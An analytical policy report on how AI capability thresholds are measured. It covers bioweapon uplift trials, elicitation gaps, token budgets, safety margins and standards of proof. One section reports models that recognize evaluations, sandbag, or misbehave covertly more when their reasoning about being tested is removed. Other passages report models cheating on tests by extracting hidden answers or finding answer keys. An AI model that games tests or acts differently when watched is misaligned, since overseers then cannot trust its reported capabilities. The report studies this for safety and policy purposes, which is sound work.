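Anthropic used a harder task and better-qualified people to test Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee failure of the work. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.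 The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet, but every protocol had at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. This threshold depends only on how well people do with the model, so a model could cross it without providing any uplift if the control group did equally well. Anthropic has since released stronger Mythos models, so the trial no longer covers its most capable system.

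Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published the most explicit definition in July 2026. They call uplift "material" if the gain on at least one measure of a plan's quality is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of that measure's range. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve a plan they already have. Their trials covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and involved 527 people and a frontier model that was not yet on the market. In biology, they compared the plans of 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 plans written without it. They found no material uplift for biological weapons, but they did find it for radiological ones.

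This definition is close to a rule, because two statisticians with the same grades would reach the same result. It also shows what someone has to decide to write such a rule. On a scale from 0% to 100%, an increase in the estimated chance of success from 2% to 11% would not count as material, although the chance would be 5.5 times as high, while an increase from 50% to 60% could. Because the increase must also be statistically significant, the outcome depends on the number of volunteers. A developer with a moderately helpful model would be more likely to stay below the line if it ran a smaller trial.

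In November 2026, Reflection ran an even smaller planning trial. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open model. The average grade was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores suggest that neither model helped a typical participant much. However, no group worked without a model, so the trial cannot show how much either one adds to an internet search.

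### A trial in the laboratory

A person can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. To find out whether models help with the physical work, the research organization Active Site ran a trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction in the tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly selected half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other half could not use AI.

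The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the control group did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The interval is so wide because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

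Other results were more favorable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The gap was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

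A certifier could use these results to support quite different conclusions. The main measure shows no detectable help, the cell task shows some, and the pooled estimate suggests a modest benefit that may be zero. A clause that covers any model able to "significantly help" does not specify which measure to use. If the certifier used Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8, the pooled range would fall just below it. Yet the available models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had been unable to rule out significant help.

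The trial also became outdated quickly. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. In METR's account, one of the researchers counts four launches of frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for over a year. The researcher recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. In February 2026, when the results came out, Anthropic described the evidence from such studies as still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

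### Why the results disagree

Three of these studies included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's figures below are for that model alone, while participants in the other two studies could also use models from OpenAI and Google. The results range from a large benefit to a slight disadvantage.

| Study and measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on written and computer tasks | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |
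| Anthropic: average grade for a plan, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues: completion of three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Part of the explanation is that a grader can give credit for a plan that is half right, but an experiment that is half right usually fails. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in precise technical language. A novice at the bench has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show how a procedure should look.

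A series of steps can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a project has two easier steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a hard one with a 2% chance. A novice would complete all three 0.5% of the time. A model that makes both easier steps certain, but doesn't help with the hard one, raises the overall rate to 2%. That is a fourfold increase, but in a trial with 77 people per group, researchers would expect only one or two successes with the model and probably none without it. A written test of the easier steps would show a large benefit that the laboratory trial would almost certainly miss.

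The control groups had different resources too. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, argues that the proper comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. That was a natural choice in 2023, but organizers now have to block access to AI before they can use the internet as a baseline. Active Site blocked AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search results, and four people in its control group still reported using AI occasionally. Reflection's comparison with another open model is closer to what people can obtain now, but a developer that chooses this baseline will find little uplift whenever a rival has already released an equally capable model.

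Finally, the trials used different kinds of volunteers. For its biology trial, Amazon's team sought people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Reflection chose people with no scientific education. In the laboratory trial, half the participants came from biological fields. Anthropic's clause on known weapons refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, and none of these groups exactly matches that description.

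Researchers could adjust for the mismatch more easily if they knew whether a user's training in biology increases or reduces the benefit of a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought instead that it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to spot errors outside their own field. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed the effect of AI on the cell task, the only task with enough successes to check.

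### What the trials show about real attacks

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be "materially lowering" one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialized expertise. They also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They think developers and governments should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology much easier or install stronger protections before it is widely released.

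Others doubt that a model's written answers are good evidence of how much it would help someone make a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial strengthened the doubt, because models that beat experts on exams did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. According to METR's author, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

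The same author warns that a trial may understate what a model makes possible. Many volunteers are slow to learn how to use AI well, and outsiders may later build tools that make a model more useful. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photo of their work for the model to examine. A determined attacker might also keep trying for longer than eight weeks. But the participants who used AI most did no better on the cell task than those who used it least, so more effort may not have changed the result.

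The trial could also have made the work look easier than it is. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the project into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this and avoid detection. That lowers the chance of success with or without a model, but it doesn't show whether uplift is higher or lower outside the trial. For instance, a model might help a lot with finding suppliers, or not at all.

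The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives each kind of test a different role. If a new model scores consistently lower on exams than one that developers already consider safe, they can reasonably infer that it is safe too. If it scores higher, they need to test whether it removes a specific obstacle to an attack, such as a lack of laboratory skill, or simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model. Exams worked well for showing that models were safe while models were weak. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic said that its models now pass most of the quick tests, which puts them in a "zone of ambiguity" where the results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low but are not strong evidence that it is high.

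Even an exact measure of uplift would not show how much the danger had grown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On their view, the uplift ratio from a trial should not be used directly as an estimate of the increase in risk.

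Anthropic has had to interpret its own wording without such a measure. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, its clause on novel weapons still covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" many models already did so by making such people more productive in general. It rejected that reading because the result did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and asked instead whether the model was comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. Outside specialists rated the model on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4.

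Anthropic has since reworded that clause, but "significantly help" still applies to known weapons. In April, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for these weapons. Its June 2026 assessment of the next model, Mythos 5, shows that the ordinary meaning of "significantly" does little to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons.

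## The gap between tested and attainable capability

Showing that an AI model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can break into computers of that kind, but if it fails, the testers may have worded the request badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what people could get the model to do. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the score and what the model could do if testers put in more effort. This gap matters most when a developer wants to show that a capability trigger does not apply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

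A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because they can occur by chance. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A tester who sees ten failures in ten attempts can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 26%, and would need about 100 straight failures to lower that bound to 3%. Even then, the bound applies only to the prompts and tools used in the test.

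Successes need checking too, because a model can cheat. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Whether a law with a 40-hour threshold covered the model would have depended on how the scorer treated cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

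### Where the gap comes from

Small differences in prompts and scaffolds can change a score considerably. When METR (2024) tried two publicly available agent programs, both performed noticeably worse than METR's own simple one, although all three used the same model. Unusual prompts can also reveal behavior that ordinary ones do not. The Singapore agenda mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people wrote in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

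Further training can improve a model's performance more than scaffolding does. METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. The version with only pre-training succeeded 5% of the time, and OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%. METR then added scaffolding, which included better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

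Safety training can hide a model's abilities, because a model that refuses a dangerous request scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered well. Developers therefore often test versions that rarely refuse. For example, OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers leave the refusals on, they measure the model and its safeguards together, and the result understates what the model could do for someone who gets around the safeguards.

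Testers also run out of time. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the basic version of GPT-4 and thought better results were likely possible. Developers may keep improving a model while outsiders test it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological evaluations generally assess one AI tool at a time, while real work might combine several. The report says it is unclear whether such evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

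Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare the gains from different techniques. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

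Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks while staying well below a compute threshold of 10^26. The estimates are rough because the survey included no new experiments and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Developers also now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into many models before release, so adding them again would not produce the same gain.

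### How much difference effort makes

More recent work shows how much the timing of a trigger can depend on the testers' effort. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The paper therefore gives two forecasts for the best models' scores in January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best methods then in public use. The gap between forecasts was smaller on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, at 55% and 66%, perhaps because people had put less work into raising scores on it.

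The forecasts had models reaching 90% on the software test in March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 with the simple scaffold. If a law set its threshold at that score, the difference in elicitation would change the forecast trigger date by almost two years. Both dates were very uncertain, and the forecasting method did not account for models that improve by using more computation while working on a task.

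That kind of computation has since become a major source of the gap. Testers usually limit it with a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, that would be a little over five points, so the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens unless its progress leveled off first. A run capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an individual attacker could afford many of them.

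In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* applied the same idea to time horizons, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older models. A test with a fixed budget may therefore miss more of new models' ability each year, even if testers run it the same way.

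Larger token budgets do not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for six models on five public tests, run with far more tokens than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, by an average of 12 percentage points. Going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on the software test SWE-Bench Pro, and a much larger increase added 0.3 on the medical test HealthBench. Specialized scaffolds may not help either. METR (2026) found in February that Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, than with METR's general-purpose scaffold, and that quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result.

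AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It may therefore help less in biology, where an experiment can take weeks to succeed or fail. This would fit the laboratory trial described earlier, in which the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells. However, no one has tested this explanation directly.

### One attempt or ten

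The number of attempts can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a trigger covers any model with at least a 50% chance of completing a task. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts falls well below that threshold if the test protocol allows only one. The same model meets the threshold if the protocol allows seven or more attempts, and with ten its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

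A model's score falls when it must succeed on every attempt. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed ten times out of ten only 35% of the time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the same method can score well when any correct answer counts and poorly when the test measures reliability. Which measure is better depends on the harm. Someone attacking a computer network may be able to try hundreds of times and need only one success, while someone growing a pathogen may run out of materials after a few failures.

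The formula also assumes that the model has the same 10% chance of solving each task. If it instead always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its score will stay at 10% however often it tries. Actual results lie between these extremes. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, scores rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

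An attacker who makes repeated attempts also has to recognize which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. A protocol that counts the best of ten answers therefore assumes the attacker can tell which is best. That assumption is reasonable for a break-in, where it is obvious whether the attempt worked, but more doubtful for written laboratory instructions.

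### Models that recognize tests

Testers can close much of the gap by trying harder, but this may not work if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. For example, a model might deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. They measured the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. But more realistic tests are harder to recognize. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at distinguishing AISI's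 runs on standard coding tasks from real coding sessions by its staff.

It is less clear how often models think about being tested when nobody asks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview stated it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while analysis of its internal activity found signs of this 6.5% of the time. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that the newer model recognizes fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

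A model's behavior can change when it recognizes that it is being tested. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. That experiment measured the model's tendency to misbehave, but a capability trigger depends on what a model is able to do. There is less evidence about how often recognizing a test lowers a model's capability score. METR's report on GPT-5, which Ivanov quotes on LessWrong, found that the model refused more tasks when a planted label described them as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. Apollo has observed several models deliberately underperforming on capability tests, but gives no rate for this in ordinary use. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that sandbagging by GPT-5 was unlikely, after an automated review of the model's reasoning and after OpenAI answered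 a list of questions about its methods.

A test can also overstate a model's capability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key during a test of web research. A certifier who learns that a model recognized a test therefore cannot just add points to its score, because recognizing the test might have raised it.

### The price of a safety margin

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50 points on some test. A new model scores 42, so its developer releases it without them. Four months later, outside programmers write a scaffold that lets the model search technical manuals and check its own work, and its score rises to 52. The developer has not changed the model, but it now exceeds the threshold, and thousands of people may already be using it.

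A safety margin deals with this gap by starting the duty at a lower score. With a threshold of 50 and a margin of eight points, the duty would begin at 42, and the developer would have had to install the safeguards before release. But the duty would also cover models that would never have reached 50.

In an invented example, forty models have scores spread evenly from 34 to 50, and later improvements add anything from 0 to 16 points to each score, with every amount equally likely. Half of the models will eventually reach 50.

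| Duty begins at | Models covered | Covered models that later reach 50 | False alarms | Models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 42 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 34 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The first eight points of margin catch fifteen dangerous models and cause five false alarms, while the next eight catch five more dangerous models and cause fifteen more false alarms. Each false alarm could mean a delayed release, a more restricted product or money spent on unnecessary safeguards, so a legislature has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

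Setting a margin also requires estimating how much models will improve after testing, which nobody knows in advance. In METR's experiments with GPT-4, a margin of 20 points would have been too small if testers had used the version that had only been pre-trained, while eight points would have covered all the improvement METR achieved if they had used the finished model. A margin that suited GPT-4 may be too small now, because newer models gain more from large token budgets.

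Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. It described these figures as conservative. The model in the ten-attempt example would pass under this rule despite failing nine times.

A margin can also be a period of time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the risk would stay low if time horizons grew quickly for another six months, and concluded that it would unless the trend broke. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month margin would have to allow for horizons about 2.4 times as long. Unlike a margin of a fixed number of points, a margin of time expires, and someone then has to test again.

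The right size for the margin also depends on how much control the developer keeps. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and add safeguards later, so Davidson and colleagues think it may need a smaller margin. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer that publishes the weights should do its elicitation testing before release, because it will have no control afterward.

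### Three meanings of "capable"

Because of the elicitation gap, a legislature that wants to cover "capable" models must choose among three triggers. A legal duty could apply when a model is capable, when someone has shown that it is, or when people could make it capable with a stated amount of effort. The model that scored 42 and later 52 shows how these triggers differ.

If the trigger is that the model *is* capable of something, the outside programmers' later result suggests that the duty applied from the beginning, because they used the same model the developer had released. The developer might have broken the law on the day of release without any way of knowing it. A court could avoid this by reading "capable" to mean capable with the tools that existed at the time, but the word alone does not require that reading. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that capability is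 "elicited, not intrinsic", which would make such a clause incomplete until someone specifies how much effort goes into eliciting the capability.

If a rule applies to any model that "can" do something, a certifier can confirm that a model is capable after one genuine success, but can never fully confirm that it isn't. Two careful certifiers with the same failed tests could disagree about whether a model is capable because one expects better scaffolds and the other doesn't. Company policies that cover a model if it "can" significantly help someone have this problem unless another part of the policy specifies how hard to test.

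If the trigger is that someone *has shown* the model to be capable, the duty begins only with the score of 52. This version is the easiest to apply consistently because it depends on a dated, recorded event. But a developer can avoid the duty by testing badly or not at all. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring tests and counting results from outsiders. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the testing conditions, which would at least let others see how much effort went into a low score. Even so, the duty would often start after the model was in use.

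If the duty applies when people *could make* the model capable with a stated amount of effort, the answer depends on whether the new scaffold falls within that amount. If the law specifies up to $20,000 of programming work and the scaffold cost $5,000, the duty applied before release, and a diligent developer could have found that out. If the scaffold cost $2 million, the duty did not apply and still doesn't, though a cheaper scaffold might change that later. METR's (2024) example protocol follows this approach, aiming to measure what people could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Deciding what is "plausible" still depends heavily on the tester's judgment.

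This third wording matches the danger most closely, because it covers what an attacker could do and specifies how thoroughly the developer must test. However, it takes the most drafting and works only if lawmakers can describe the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this point about testing in general. A developer can imitate a particular group of users by using testers with at least as much skill and money, but it probably cannot imitate "the entirety of the ML research community", which may spend years improving a published model.

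### Fixing the effort in advance

A legislature can make the third wording precise by defining the effort in a test protocol that sets the number of attempts, the token budget and the list of tools. Developers would then know before release what the law required, as they did under the test-score draft in the Larch example.

Some disputes would remain. GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons came from one set of test runs, so a protocol would also need rules about cheating, and someone would have to decide whether an unfamiliar trick broke those rules. Models that scored close to the threshold would pass or fail partly by chance.

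People would then argue less about the model and more about whether the protocol's limits matched what attackers could do. The answer also changes over time. An early scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens. A limit of 1 million later became common, but models still scored well below what they reached with 10 million. If a law had fixed the limit at 100,000 tokens, developers could have complied fully and learned little about what their models could do. A budget in dollars would last longer than one in tokens because it buys more computation as prices fall, but it would still miss the gains from better scaffolds unless testers had to use the best ones available.

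Drafters could instead define the required testing effort by its purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that tells testers to match the resources "available to actors in threat models relevant to each tracked capability". Such a clause would not go out of date, but applying it requires the judgment that a protocol was supposed to remove. The assessment scored the policy 75% on this point and noted that the company did not specify what resources it assumed those actors have.

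Lawmakers could also fix a stopping rule, under which testers would keep raising the budget until the score stopped improving. The rule would be the same for every model, but the amount of testing would vary. McFadyen and colleagues use a suitable definition, counting growth as weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls a minimum informative budget. However, all ten models that AISI tested on its shorter cyber tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Under a stopping rule, their developers would have had to keep paying for larger tests without knowing when they could stop. A spending cap would solve that problem, but lawmakers would again have to choose and defend a number.

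Moving the dispute to the protocol still has some value, because people would argue about the budget and the tools before they knew which models would pass. A dispute about a finished model happens when its developer has a lot of money at stake. The people who write the protocol would take over much of the certifier's power, as the designers of the breath test did.

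## What counts as proof that a threshold was crossed

A test protocol can specify how hard testers must try, but drafters must also decide how strong the results must be before a duty begins. The three main options are to start the duty when a model is shown to have crossed the threshold, when a crossing can't be ruled out, or when one is expected. The same evidence can meet one of these conditions but not another, and AI companies have made decisions on all three grounds since 2025.

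### Who has to prove what

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has crossed its threshold. If the law requires proof, the duty begins only when q is high, say 90%. The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants the duty to apply, usually a regulator. This requirement gives developers a reason to test weakly, and its typical error is to leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

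If the duty applies unless the developer can rule out a crossing, it begins when q is low, say 10%. The developer has to produce the evidence, and any gaps count against it. California drivers face a similar burden at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08%, where the law presumes impairment and leaves them to rebut it. The typical error under such a rule is a false alarm. The duty can also be hard to end, because failed attempts to elicit an ability never fully establish that the model lacks it. "Rule out" is vague without a figure, since one certifier may have 1% in mind and another 20%.

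A duty based on expectation begins when a threshold is likely enough to be crossed at some later date. It can start before there is a model to test, while the developer still has time to build safeguards. The burden of proof falls on whoever makes the forecast. For example, *AI and Biological Risk*, an online forecast, gives late 2026 as the time when AI could help experts develop novel biological weapons. A law that relied on this forecast would impose its duties then, whatever tests of current models showed. The date could be too early or too late, and nobody could check it in advance.

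A simple calculation links the choice of condition to the cost of mistakes. Suppose that an unnecessary duty costs F and a missed crossing costs M. Imposing the duty is then the cheaper choice on average when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the duty should begin when the probability that the threshold was crossed reaches 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should begin at 50%, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, at 90%. A legislature that insists on proof is, intentionally or not, treating false alarms as the worse mistake.

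### Precautionary decisions about biology

Anthropic's policy in early 2025 put the burden of proof on the company, which could release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to a threshold therefore needed stronger safeguards even without crossing it.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model this applied to. The planning trial had not ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections in May 2025, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), without determining that it had. These protections included programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

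OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google sets that level below the threshold itself as a safety margin.

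In 2026, Anthropic moved from doubt to a positive finding on whether its models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. In April it found it hard to be confident about Mythos Preview. In June it wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having these capabilities, which left room for doubt. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "has" them.

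If a law had required proof, a duty on known weapons might have begun only with one of these later models, more than a year after Anthropic acted. It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The laboratory trial that included it found no detectable benefit on its main measure, so the May 2025 decision may have been a false alarm. Even if it was, Anthropic already had working filters when it built models it had less doubt about.

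The uncertainty now concerns the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released that model with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In 2025, Anthropic had treated doubt as enough reason to activate stronger protections. In these later cases, it seems to have relied on its best estimate, which is closer to asking whether the model more likely than not crossed the threshold. The practical difference may be small, because for novel weapons Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

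OpenAI was unsure about Astra's cyber capabilities but reached a finding in less than a month. Testers can learn within hours whether an attack on a computer worked, but a trial of laboratory skills can take months.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it expected thresholds to govern its own conduct and hoped that crossing one would also bring agreement. The company would install its safeguards, publish its evidence, and use that evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

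In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell conclusively whether they had passed it, given the state of evaluation science. In biology, for example, it placed its models in the "zone of ambiguity", where there was strong evidence of neither low risk nor high risk.

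With the figures used above, the zone covers every value of q between 10% and 90%. A duty that applies unless someone rules out a crossing begins when a model enters the zone at 10%, while one that requires proof of a crossing begins when the model leaves it at 90%. Better tests would narrow the zone by moving q toward 0% or 100%, but only if testers finish them before newer models replace the one under study.

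Acting on uncertain evidence worked better for Anthropic's own safeguards than for persuading others. The company acknowledged that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A rival can easily dismiss a warning that a danger is merely possible. A legislature can bind every developer at once without persuading them, but it must justify imposing burdens on companies whose models may be safe.

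Those costs also affect how much caution a company can sustain. Anthropic reported that it could install the ASL-3 protections on its own at a reasonable cost, but warned that it might not be able to do the same at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that described the most demanding security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". In the formula, a higher F raises the probability at which a duty is worth imposing, unless the harm from a miss also rises. A company that acts on a 10% chance when filters are cheap may want much stronger evidence before it halts development.

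### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number, so it might seem easier to prove than "significantly help". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four parts:

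1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
2. The pace must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
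4. It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

The three parts of this clause require different levels of proof. Anthropic must either observe the doubling or expect it, AI only has to be a plausible cause, and further acceleration has to be likely.

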